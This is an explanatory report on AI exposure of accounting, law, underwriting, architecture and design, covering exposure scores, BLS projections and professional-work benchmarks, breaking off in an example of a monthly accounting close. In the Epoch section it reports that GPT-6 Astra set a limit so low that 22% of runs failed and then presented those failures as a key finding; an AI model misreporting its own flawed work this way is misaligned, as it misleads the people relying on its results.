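# Which high-skill professions are most exposed to automation by AI, generative design and blockchain records

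## What exposure means and how it is measured

High-skill professions require years of study or supervised practice, and their clients rely on the judgement of the person they hire. Examples are accounting, law, insurance underwriting (deciding whether to insure someone, and at what price), architecture and graphic design. Spreadsheets, legal databases, pricing models, drafting software and photo editors changed these professions long ago, but people still did most of the reading, writing and drawing. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, economists, government statisticians and AI companies have tried to estimate how much of that remaining work software could take over, which they call exposure.

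Generative AI produces text, images, code or drawings from instructions, and an AI agent is a generative AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task with many steps. Generative design software searches many design options for those that best meet stated goals and limits, such as the lightest beam that will carry a given load. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep, and its past entries are very hard to alter, which makes it relevant to people whose job is to check records. The published exposure scores cover AI, mostly language models, so they don't measure what generative design or blockchains can do.

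All five professions turn information into something that other people rely on or pay for: a set of accounts, a contract, an insurance policy, a building plan or a logo. But accountants and underwriters work largely with numbers, lawyers with text, and architects and graphic designers with images, and generative AI has not improved at the same pace in all three. The professions also differ in who takes responsibility for the result. A public accountant who signs an audit opinion, a lawyer who files a brief and an architect who seals a drawing each hold a licence they can lose. An underwriter acts on authority from an insurer, and a graphic designer needs no one's permission. Taking responsibility for a piece of work is called sign-off, and a technology can do all the work before sign-off without being able to take that responsibility.

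### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation treat a job as a set of tasks. An auditor reads contracts, samples transactions, questions the client's staff and writes a report. A program that is good at reading contracts may be useless at questioning staff. Most of the research takes its task lists from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists 20 to 30 tasks for each of about 830 occupations.

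Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could do or speed up. Researchers estimate theoretical exposure by judging what a technology can do, and observed exposure from records of what people use AI for at work. EIG's *AI and Jobs* (2025) treats workers as more exposed the more of their occupation's tasks AI can perform.

Neither version distinguishes automation, in which the technology does a task in place of a person, from augmentation, in which it helps a person who still does the task. For example, software automates invoice processing when it codes an invoice and posts it to the ledger without anyone checking it, while a model augments a lawyer's work when it writes a first draft that the lawyer then rewrites.

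Displacement, unlike exposure, is a measured loss of jobs, hours, pay or hiring that a technology causes. Exposure does not imply displacement. In *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*, Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025) of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) give the example of smartphones, which probably changed daily tasks in many workplaces but displaced few workers. Much of the confusion about AI and work comes from reading exposure scores as displacement forecasts.

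### From task ratings to a score

Many theoretical scores go back to *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock. It scores each O*NET task 1 if a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could alone at least halve the time the task takes, 0.5 if this would require additional software built on top of the model, and 0 otherwise. People who knew language models well produced one set of ratings, and GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, produced another. Eloundou and Mishkin worked for OpenAI, though nobody has shown that this biased the ratings.

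An occupation's score is the average of its task ratings, with more weight given to tasks that take more time. Suppose an occupation called permit adviser has four tasks.

| Task | Share of working time | Rating | Adds to theoretical score | Use of AI at work | Adds to observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters | 40% | 1 | 40 points | Yes, as an assistant | 20 points |
| Checking applications against a database | 30% | 0.5 | 15 points | None | 0 |
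| Updating case files | 20% | 0.5 | 10 points | None | 0 |
| Inspecting sites | 10% | 0 | 0 | None | 0 |
| Whole job | 100% | | **65%** | | **20%** |

The adviser's theoretical score of 65% is an index for ranking her job against others. It doesn't measure the share of her work that AI could do or the share of her hours it could save. If a model doubled the speed at which she wrote letters, it would save 20 hours in every 100. If somebody also built software that doubled her speed on the two middle tasks, the saving would rise to 45 hours.

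The score also depends heavily on the half weight given to tasks that need extra software. Eloundou and colleagues published versions that give these tasks no weight or full weight. With the same task ratings, the permit adviser scores 40% under the first and 90% under the second.

The observed score of 20% follows a method that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced in March 2026. In Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI*, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory take records of what people ask Claude to do, both in the chat window and through the programming interface used by other software, and match them to O*NET tasks. A task counts as covered if Eloundou and colleagues rated it above zero and it appears often enough in work-related use. A covered task gets full weight if Claude fully automates it and half weight if Claude only assists. A job's score is the average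 across its tasks, weighted by time spent. The adviser's letters take up 40% of her time and Claude only assists with them, so they contribute 20 points, and her other tasks contribute none.

Observed exposure can exceed theoretical exposure, because a fully automated task gets full weight in the observed score even if its theoretical rating is only 0.5. If a company connected Claude to its own systems and automated the letters, the database checks and the case files, the adviser's observed score would be 90%, above her theoretical 65%. The two percentages are therefore not quite on the same scale, although charts often draw observed exposure as a small area inside a larger theoretical one.

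Even so, the gap between theoretical and observed exposure is large. In computer and mathematical occupations, Anthropic puts theoretical exposure at 94% and observed exposure at 33%. About 30% of American workers, including cooks, bartenders and lifeguards, have an observed score of zero because their tasks hardly appear in the data. Massenkoff and McCrory suggest that the shortfall may be due to model limitations, legal constraints, the need for special software, and steps where a human must verify the result. They give the example of authorising drug refills, a task rated 1 for theoretical exposure that nobody seems to use Claude for.

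The theoretical ratings from 2023 were mostly right about which tasks people would bring to a language model. Tasks rated 1 account for 68% of observed Claude use, and tasks rated 0 account for only 3%. The raters were not trying to predict how many people would use a model for these tasks.

### The four BLS categories

In August 2026 the American government added a measure of its own, or rather an average of other people's. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* sort 831 occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure by combining five sources. Three are theoretical:

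- Felten, Raj and Seamans, working with data from 2020, had survey respondents judge whether ten AI applications, taken one at a time, related to the abilities that jobs require.
- Eloundou and colleagues rated tasks as described above. BLS uses six versions of their score and takes the middle value.
- Eisfeldt, Schubert, Taska and Zhang applied the same rating scheme, but had an older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, do the rating.

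The other two are Anthropic's observed exposure and a Microsoft measure by Tomlinson and colleagues, who matched conversations with the Copilot assistant to work activities and accounted for how often the assistant succeeded.

These sources use different units, so BLS converts each score into a rank, which is the share of occupations that score strictly lower on that source. It then takes the median rank among the theoretical sources and the median among the observed ones. For example, an occupation ranked at 0.70, 0.80 and 0.95 in theory, and at 0.40 and 0.60 in observed use, gets the pair 0.80 and 0.50. A clustering algorithm, which groups nearby points, sorts all the pairs into the four categories. Some sources don't cover every occupation, so BLS predicted 211 of the 4,155 values it needed from the other data.

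The exposure categories are relative, so "very high" means high compared with other occupations. If AI became twice as capable at every task, the ranks would barely change. BLS states that the categories do not forecast employment, wages or productivity, and that they do not distinguish automation from augmentation.

According to TechInformed, a technology news site, 206 occupations are in the top category, about a quarter of the total. Customer service representatives and web developers are both in it, but BLS projects that the country will lose 141,800 customer service jobs by 2035, a fall of 5%, and that web developer jobs will grow by nearly 4%.

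### Where the five professions stand

Anthropic's results cover 22 broad occupational groups. Euronews' *How AI will reshape work* (2026) gives business and finance, which includes accountants and underwriters, a theoretical exposure of 94.3%, level with computer and mathematical work at the top of the list. Office and administrative work, which includes bookkeeping clerks, is at 90%. Dezeen's *Architects and engineers among professions most automatable by AI according to Anthropic* puts architecture and engineering, which includes architects and drafters (who prepare technical drawings), at 70%, and arts, design and media, which includes graphic designers, at 68%.

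Observed exposure varies much more between the professions, and it is close to zero for architecture and engineering. This may be partly because architects and engineers make their drawings and building models in specialist software, so little of this work passes through a chatbot.

Group averages are rough, though. Computer and mathematical occupations average 33% observed exposure, but computer programmers alone reach 74.5%, the highest of any occupation in The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption*. Customer service representatives follow at 70.1% and data entry keyers at 67.1%. None of the five professions is in the top ten, but financial analysts are. They share a group with accountants and underwriters, so the group's score must come partly from people who do rather different work.

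For law, Machovec and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that 44% of the profession's tasks are susceptible to automation, the second-highest share of any profession in that study. This figure is not comparable with the 94% for business and finance, because the two come from different methods with different thresholds. The BLS researchers expect with some confidence that generative AI will affect paralegals more than lawyers. Paralegals do much of the document review, while lawyers must check what the model produces, and clients may prefer to talk to a lawyer. Anthropic lists representing clients in court among the tasks AI cannot yet do.

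The pattern may hold in other professions. Bookkeeping clerks and drafters do more of the preparation, while accountants and architects do more of the judging and signing. A combined score for "accounting" or "architecture" doesn't show which occupation a technology is likely to affect first.

In 2025 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, published an index that covers the whole world, whereas the other scores describe American jobs. The ILO scored tasks from 0 to 1, then grouped occupations by their average score and by how much the scores vary from task to task. The top band contains only occupations with a high average score and uniformly exposed tasks. Clerical jobs dominate that band, which holds 3.3% of the world's employment, while about one worker in four has an occupation with at least some exposure. Professional jobs tend to mix more and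 less exposed tasks. An accountant, for example, may do reconciliations that a model can do, but also have to persuade a client to change a practice.

### Where the scores disagree, and what they miss

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, calculates correlations between five of these measures across jobs, where 1 would mean that two scores rise and fall exactly together. The three theoretical measures agree well with one another, at 0.78 to 0.87. Anthropic's observed score agrees less well with all of them, at 0.55 to 0.65.

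The two measures based on actual use, Anthropic's and Microsoft's, correlate at only 0.55, and Microsoft's agrees better with every theoretical measure than with Anthropic's. If both simply recorded what AI does at work, one would expect them to agree better with each other than with the theoretical measures. More likely, each reflects a particular product and the people who use it. Programmers favour Claude, and Copilot comes with Microsoft's office software.

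Edlich and Slok also found more disagreement about occupations with high average exposure than about those with low exposure, such as janitors. Most of the disagreement concerns office and professional work, which this report compares.

They nonetheless call observed usage the most accurate measure, which seems premature. The same paper reports a 2026 study by Bick and colleagues, who surveyed workers about their use of generative AI and compared the answers with chat logs. Usage in the logs tended to be classified under generic activities such as editing and programming, which missed the workers' own purpose. For example, an underwriter who asks a model to tidy a paragraph in a risk assessment may be recorded as editing text.

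Another problem is that measures based on usage logs do not show whether workers in a given occupation used AI at all, as BLS notes, because they match conversations to tasks and tasks to jobs. If a café owner uses Claude to draft the terms of a sublease, that conversation can add to the observed exposure of lawyers, though no lawyer was involved. This is somewhat informative, because the café owner might otherwise have paid a lawyer, but the score does not distinguish it from lawyers using AI for drafting.

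The most serious weakness of the theoretical scores is their age. According to BLS, they assume AI as it stood no later than mid-2023. Language models have since become far better at long tasks. Tasks that needed "additional software" earned only half a point, but much of that software now exists, some of it as agents. The permit adviser's 65% was a fair summary in 2023, but for 2026 the version of the score that gives her 90% is probably more accurate, and even the remaining 10% should be reassessed. Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, tried to fix this by having newer models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assess the tasks, but those models are now well behind the current ones.

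The other omission, image and video generation, matters most for the two design professions. Most of the five BLS sources cover only language, so a graphic designer's theoretical score is based largely on tasks that involve words, such as writing to clients or drafting captions, rather than on visual work. Pictures that a designer makes in a separate image generator don't appear in Claude's logs either. Both scores therefore probably understate graphic designers' exposure. The effect on architects' scores is less clear, because convincing pictures of buildings are a small part of what architects have to deliver.

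Finally, all five sources treat a job as a set of independent tasks. They don't account for bottlenecks, where one step that only a person can do holds up all the others, or for how doing one task teaches someone to do another. An accountant's sign-off is a bottleneck, but it takes only a few minutes, so it hardly counts in any time-weighted average.

### How BLS makes its projections

Since exposure scores are not forecasts, readers who want a forecast usually turn to the ten-year employment projections that BLS publishes every year. These are the source of nearly every statement that an American occupation "will grow by 4%". The latest edition, *Employment Projections* (2026), projects that total employment will rise 3.5%, from 170.3 million in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035.

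BLS staff project the labour force and the economy as a whole, then the output and employment of each industry, then the mix of occupations within industries. They extend historical relationships and adjust them where research gives good reason to. They also assume full employment in the final year, so the projections cannot show a recession or mass unemployment caused by AI.

The most important assumption in the BLS projections here is that productivity and technology will advance at their historical pace. BLS justifies this by noting that employers take a long time to work out how to use a new tool, which is well documented. It also acknowledges that its methods would be "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advanced much faster than before. If AI raised productivity at the same rate in every industry, projected output would rise but projected employment would not change.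 Only uneven gains would shift jobs between industries, and BLS has no data on how uneven they will be.

So BLS is cautious in adjusting its projections for AI, and two older cases show how such caution has worked out. In the 2010s many people expected driverless lorries to put truck drivers out of work. BLS judged the timing too uncertain, because of regulation and safety, and made no adjustment. That was the right decision, as the number of heavy-truck drivers rose from about 1.7 million in 2012 to over 2.2 million in 2023. BLS did adjust its projection for people who developed photographs, because digital cameras were already replacing film. It projected that employment in the occupation would fall by 23.6% between 2004 and 2014. Machovec and colleagues present this as a success because the direction was right, but employment fell by two thirds, from 86,300 to 28,800, so BLS had projected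 little more than a third of the decline.

In the current round, BLS staff looked at language models, image and video generation, and AI agents, a wider range than most of the exposure sources cover. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* reports that the resulting changes are concentrated in computing, arts and design, several kinds of business and office work, sales, and legal services. Of the five professions, only architecture falls outside those areas.

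Massenkoff and McCrory at Anthropic found that BLS projects slightly slower growth for occupations with higher observed exposure, about 0.6 percentage points less over ten years for every 10 points of exposure. They take this as some support for their measure because they treat the BLS projections as independent of it. The projections are only partly independent, because BLS staff used Felten's and Eloundou's scores to decide which occupations to research for AI effects, and Anthropic's measure includes Eloundou's ratings.

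### The 2013 forecast, looked back on

*The Future of Employment*, published in 2013 by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford, is the best-known attempt to forecast the automation of jobs. It estimated the probability of computerisation for 702 American occupations. Frey, Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers first labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical model to predict the label from nine O*NET variables, which describe how much a job depends on perception and manipulation, creative intelligence or social intelligence. They expected these three "engineering bottlenecks" to be hard to automate. After applying the model to all 702 occupations, they concluded that 47% of American jobs were at high risk, perhaps within a decade or two, so the forecast is now old enough to check.

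A probability of 99% means that, according to the model, the occupation almost certainly resembles those the researchers labelled automatable. It does not mean that 99% of the jobs would disappear, and it does not indicate when any would. The results below cover the five professions, their supporting occupations and, for comparison, programmers.

| Occupation | Probability of computerisation (2013) | Risk band |
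|---|---|---|
| Insurance underwriters | 99% | High |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 98% | High |
| Accountants and auditors | 94% | High |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | 94% | High |
| Architectural and civil drafters | 52% | Medium |
| Computer programmers | 48% | Medium |
| Graphic designers | 8% | Low |
| Lawyers | 3.5% | Low |
| Architects | 1.8% | Low |

Frey and Osborne rank accounting and underwriting near the top for automation risk, and design, law and architecture near the bottom. They thought of automation as affecting routine work, and accounting and underwriting looked routine. Design required originality, law required persuasion, and architecture required a mix of such skills.

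Those bottlenecks have not limited generative AI. Kristen Broady of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago matched 73 occupations from the Microsoft usage study with their 2013 automation probabilities. The occupations that Frey and Osborne considered low-risk have an average AI applicability score of 28.1%, against 17.1% for the high-risk ones.

Broady then compared employment in 2019 and 2024. On average, it fell by 2.6% in the high-risk occupations and 6.3% in the moderate-risk ones, and rose by 1.9% in the low-risk ones, which looks like mild support for Frey and Osborne's 2013 forecast. But single occupations heavily affect two of these averages. In the high-risk group, employment of fashion and other models rose by 130.6%, and without it the average would be a fall of about 6.4%. The low-risk group includes a 78.7% fall among "surgical assistants/physician assistants", which is almost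 certainly a mismatch between old and new occupation codes. Without it, the group's average growth is about 6.4%. With both occupations removed, the figures support the forecast rather better than the published ones do, though pay rose by more than a fifth in all three groups, and much of the support comes from jobs such as telemarketing, where employment fell by half.

None of the five professions is among those 73 occupations, so the figures for them come from BLS employment counts. Employment of accountants and auditors rose by roughly a fifth, from about 1.28 million in 2012 to 1.56 million in 2023. Over the same period, the number of lawyers rose from about 760,000 to 859,000, while the number of graphic designers barely changed, from about 260,000 to 267,000. The number of architects also grew. The model had rated underwriters' work as almost certainly automatable, but there were about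 106,000 underwriters in 2012 and still more than 100,000 a decade later.

Accountants, with an estimated automation risk of 94%, added jobs faster than lawyers, with an estimated risk of 3.5%. Graphic designers, also rated low-risk, had the weakest growth of the three. AI Job Watch's *Accountants and Auditors* page still displays the 94% under the label "High Risk", a few lines away from a BLS projection that the profession will grow.

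Newer scores have similar problems. The economist Gad Levanon compared the Felten and Eloundou scores with federal employment figures for 2025. Both scores rate much professional work as at least as exposed as clerical work, yet clerical and sales jobs fell sharply while growth in much professional and managerial employment sped up. For one of the two scores, more exposed occupations tended to grow more (a correlation of 0.28).

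## How AI systems perform on samples of professional work

Researchers calculate exposure scores by rating what a model could do or counting what people ask it to do, without examining the finished work. Several research groups have used a slower method, giving AI systems whole pieces of paid work and having people judge the results.

GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in 2026, scores 84.9% on one test of professional work and 6.3% on another. Both figures are probably about right, and most of the gap comes from differences in the tasks and in how people mark the answers.

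### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test OpenAI published in autumn 2025, covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. They are the mostly digital jobs with the largest total wages in each sector. The list includes lawyers and accountants, but not insurance underwriters, architects or graphic designers.

Practitioners with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on work they had done in their jobs. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable that the practitioner produced, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal document. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average, and a few take weeks. OpenAI has published 220 of the 1,320 tasks, five per occupation, and the scores come from those 220.

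To grade a task, another expert from the same occupation reads the request and ranks two or more unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The score is the share of the model's deliverables that graders rated as good as or better than the human's. A model exactly as good as the experts would score a little above 50%, because ties count in its favour.

In the first round Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, with 47.6%. Graders liked its formatting and layout, while OpenAI's GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Some of GPT-5's faults were simple, such as the stray black squares in more than half of its PDFs. These disappeared once OpenAI told the model to check how its pages looked before submitting them. This and similar instructions raised its score by about five points.

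Human graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so a fair part of any score reflects taste. The comparisons were also not perfectly blind, because Claude tended to write in the first person and xAI's Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

Scores have risen quickly since. *LLM Benchmark Watch*, a site that collects test results, lists a score of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, which would mean that graders preferred the human's work only about one time in seven. The test may not be useful for much longer. OpenAI gave no GDPval result for its later model GPT-6 Astra, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026).

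### The Remote Labor Index

The *Remote Labor Index* uses a harder test, which is whether a paying client would accept the work. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, built it mostly from jobs on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers, bought samples of their past work and kept 240 projects. The projects span 23 kinds of work, including architecture, graphic design, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very long projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

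Each project comes with the brief, the input files and the freelancer's own deliverable. Evaluators compare the AI's version with the freelancer's and give it one of three grades:

1. It falls short of the freelancer's work, and a reasonable client would reject it.
2. It meets the brief as well as the freelancer's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets that standard and is better overall.

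The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects graded 2 or 3. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project, but found that a design could meet every item and still look amateurish.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators, with the majority of three deciding each grade. This is weaker evidence of reliable grading than it seems, because nearly every project fails. Two people who each passed 2.5% of the projects at random would agree about 95% of the time.

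The best score at launch, in October 2025, was 2.5%, or six of 240 projects, achieved by Manus, a general-purpose AI agent. A panel of 40 judges marked the work, according to Semafor's *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*.

By July 2026 the best score had risen to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved it, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI (2026) gives Fable 5 a score of 16.1%. That figure covers only 218 projects because American export controls interrupted the evaluation, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) by the Chinese outlet 新智元. If Fable 5 had failed all the missing projects, it would have scored 14.6%, still well ahead of the other models.

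The rise from 2.5% reflects better working conditions as well as better models. The early agents could spend up to $30 on each project. In July the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and each agent had up to 24 hours and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. A separate critic agent also reviewed the work and sent it back for changes. A firm using AI seriously would probably do something similar, so the July figure is more realistic. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, and today's best models would probably score higher still.

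### A bathroom, from brief to grade

In one of the architecture projects, a client wants a bathroom redesigned and supplies twelve files, including a scanned cadastral plan (the official drawing of a property), site photographs and measurements. The client asks for a clean floor plan with dimensions, furniture layout options, and photorealistic renders of the new bathroom.

The agent has to work out the shape of the rooms from the scan, reconcile it with the measurements, draw the plan to scale, build a 3D model of the bathroom and produce the renders from that model. The steps depend on one another, so a wall misplaced on the plan will also be misplaced in the renders.

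GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking render of a bathroom, but it came from an image generator and did not match the plan, so a builder could not use it. GPT-5.5's 3D model was a misshapen block with no surface textures. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 produced more accurate floor plans and more detailed models, and Fable 5's were the best of the three. According to the Center for AI Safety, a client would still not accept Fable 5's submission as finished work, which puts it at grade 1, a failing grade.

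The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human judges with an AI agent. The agent was accurate on the older models used to calibrate it and ranked the models in the right order, but it gave GPT-5.5 17.9% where people gave 6.3%, and Opus 4.8 18.8% where people gave 8.3%. The Center says this is because a judge has to open the files in the right software and inspect them, which AI agents still do poorly. An architecture practice that used one model to check another's drawings would run into the same problem.

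### Two tests from autumn 2026

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, launched GDPx in November 2026 as a harder successor to GDPval. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that GDPval's tasks date from before AI agents were in real use and no longer distinguish the best models from one another. They worked with 14 specialist data companies to make 206 tasks in eleven fields, including finance and law. They left out insurance because they expect AI to earn its first large revenues elsewhere.

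When GDPx launched, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%, and nearly every model scored exactly zero on the finance and legal tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 26 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% overall and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4%. These overall scores somewhat understate the models' skill because their safety filters block some tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment.

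The zeros show that the hardest legal and financial work was still beyond the models in early November, which a GDPval average of 84.9% would not suggest. They do not show that AI is useless to lawyers, because GDPx was designed around tasks that the best models would mostly fail. By default, it also grades finance and law tasks as pass or fail, with no credit for a nearly correct answer.

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, gave six models eleven tasks from its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It marked the output against the requirements it would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch was content to hand the task over to the model.

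The leaders in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) still consider this a failure, because Epoch would have rejected every submission or sent it back for changes. The models did better on well-defined work such as coding than on work that needs judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

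Epoch repeated the exercise in November with the newest models. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none of the six met the standard for an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of general capability. OpenAI's launch page, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, advertises "professional outputs that match industry standards". Epoch's result is better evidence than OpenAI's claim, but it comes from a handful of tasks at one research organisation, and the work in the five professions is not quite the same.

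Epoch's test is also biased against the models. The researchers dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers remove each task that a model masters, the models will always appear to fail at the remaining work.

### Why the scores are so far apart

| Test | Work samples | How people mark them | First top score | Latest top score |
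|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 220 tasks from 44 occupations | Is it at least as good as an expert's version? | 47.6% (2025) | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | Would a reasonable client accept it? | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| GDPx | 206 hard tasks in 11 fields | Pass or fail in finance and law | 12% (early November 2026) | 19.3% (late November 2026) |
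| Epoch's tasks | 11 tasks from one employer | What share of the requirements does it meet? | 65% (October 2026) | None of six models met the full standard (November 2026) |

AI systems' success rate on the Remote Labor Index doesn't fall as projects get longer. Length therefore probably doesn't explain why they do worse there than on GDPval, although the median freelance project in the index takes longer than the average GDPval task. Models still fail at some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, and they finish in minutes some work that would take a person hours.

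The form of the deliverable matters more. Many GDPval tasks end in one document that the model can write and check by itself. A Remote Labor Index project often ends in a set of files that must be made in specialist software and be consistent with one another. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each of ten files right, independently of the others, it gets the whole set right only about a third of the time. Scale Labs analysed the failures after the first round and found that 45.6% involved amateurish quality, 35.7% missing or unfinished parts, and 14.8% inconsistencies, such as a house whose design changed from one view to the next. Some projects failed in more than one way.

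Marking rules can change a score just as much. In Epoch's October test, the best models scored 65%, based on the share of requirements they met. If Epoch had counted only the submissions it would have accepted without changes, the same work would have scored zero.

Scores also depend on which tasks a test includes. Agents' Last Exam, another test of long professional workflows, covers 55 fields. *GPT-5.6* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 53.6 on this test, 13.1 points above Fable 5. By that claim, Fable 5 scored 40.5, compared with 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index. No single score from these tests measures the share of professional work that AI can do.

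### What the tests show for each profession

Lawyers and accountants have the best coverage, because both are in GDPval. But GDPval has five graded tasks per occupation, so each task is worth 20 points of a profession's score, and a ranking of the two would be mostly noise. The 84.9% is an average over 44 occupations, so it doesn't show that a model matches lawyers 84.9% of the time. The law score was also zero when GDPx launched. Together, these results suggest that models can write many ordinary legal documents about as well as a lawyer but still fail at the hardest assignments. The finance tasks in GDPx are a poor guide to accounting, which is a different job.

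AI agents have done better at graphic design than their low overall scores suggest. Logos and advertisements were among the few kinds of work that agents did well enough in the first round of the Remote Labor Index. A logo can be a single image, which an image generator can make in one step. Design that has to explain something is harder. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic. The model produced a chart cluttered with information, while Epoch's own designer made a simple one.

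Architects fare worse, judging by the bathroom project, but that is only one project. The Remote Labor Index also excludes work in proprietary file formats that its evaluators could not easily display, so it may miss much of what an architecture practice produces.

GDPval does not include underwriters and GDPx excludes their industry, so the evidence on underwriting has to come from trials inside insurance companies.

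### What a work sample leaves out

Many professionals would object that these tests leave out the difficult and risky parts of the job. An accountant has to find out what the client needs, notice and request missing papers, and then take responsibility for the result. GDPval puts the full context in the request and excludes work that depends on talking to people. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that need direct contact with a client. Its briefs and input files come from the freelancer who already finished the job, so they may include details that the freelancer learned only by asking.

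In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) says he thinks Fable 5.2 is close to matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He adds that in most jobs, using a computer is just one task among many.

The test makers accept much of this criticism. In an extra experiment for GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues gave the model less context, and its performance fell. They plan more interactive versions, but defend the current one because a test of ability gives early warning, while adoption and productivity figures arrive years late. Mazeika and colleagues reply that their own projects are complete commissions and take about as long as jobs in a random sample from Upwork. They think GDPval shows how much AI can help a professional, but that only whole projects show whether it could replace one.

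Some of the tests' omissions put the models at a disadvantage. A freelancer can show a client a draft and revise it, but the agents in the Remote Labor Index get comments only from another AI, not from the client. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Semafor that he expects people and AI working together to outperform either alone.

Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the savings when a professional tries the model first and does the job herself if the result isn't good enough. Suppose that checking a draft takes one hour, doing the job takes seven, and a failed draft is worthless. If 47.6% of drafts are good enough, she spends 1 + 0.524 × 7 = 4.7 hours on average. If 84.9% are, she spends 2.1 hours. On an 11.5-hour freelance project with a 15.8% success rate, she spends 10.7 hours, so the model saves her less than an hour.

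This arithmetic assumes that the accountant can tell a good draft from a bad one in an hour, and none of the tests measures what happens if she can't. A win rate counts a loss the same whether the accounts were badly laid out or wrong. A client who receives wrong accounts will hold the accountant responsible, so she has a reason to check for longer than the graders did.

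## Accounting and auditing

The time an accountant needs to check a model's work depends on which part of the job the model did. Clerks and junior accountants record transactions and close the books each month, completing and correcting the records so the company can produce that month's statements. Tax specialists prepare returns, and auditors test whether a company's statements are right. Accountants of all kinds advise clients and managers, and a small number sign off on the results. AI has advanced furthest in recording and closing, where the work is repetitive and much of it has a right answer.

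The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) divides this work between two occupations of nearly equal size, with 1,595,200 accountants and auditors and 1,532,400 bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks in 2025. BLS's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* lists the clerks' duties as entering transactions, assigning each one to an account, checking figures and reporting differences. AI accounting software does nearly the same work. Accountants also examine statements, assess risks and explain their findings face to face.

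### One month's close

Suppose a furniture maker with 30 employees is closing its books for March. On 3 March, its software supplier emailed a $12,000 invoice for a year's use of the software from 1 March.

The work starts with invoice capture, in which a program reads the supplier, date, amount and tax from the PDF and enters them in the company's records. Older programs typically needed a template for each supplier's layout, while a language model can read an unfamiliar layout, including small print about the subscription period. A wrong amount tends to surface quickly because the supplier complains, but nobody complains if the model misses the subscription period.

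The next step is coding, the choice of an account for each item. Here the company should charge $1,000 to March as an expense and record the other $11,000 as a prepayment, an asset that it uses up over the following eleven months. If the model charges the whole $12,000 to March, that month's profit is $11,000 too low and the profit for each of the next eleven months is $1,000 too high. For a company whose year ends in December, annual profit is $2,000 too low that year and $2,000 too high the next.

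A bank reconciliation compares a company's ledger with its bank statement. Simple rules have handled the easy matches for decades, and language models help with harder ones, such as a single customer payment that covers three invoices less a bank charge. Reconciliation catches missing and duplicated payments, but not payments recorded in the wrong account or month. If a furniture maker's ledger and bank statement both show a $12,000 payment to its software supplier, the reconciliation passes even if the ledger has the payment in the wrong account.

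The company then has to estimate accruals, which are costs it has run up but has no invoice for yet. For example, a haulier might deliver furniture in March and bill for it in April. An AI agent might post $4,000 based on earlier months. An accountant who knew that the factory had sent a rush order across the country in the last week of March would ask the warehouse and post $9,000. Someone must also reverse the estimate when the invoice arrives in April. If the agent posts the invoice without reversing its estimate, the company counts $4,000 of freight twice.

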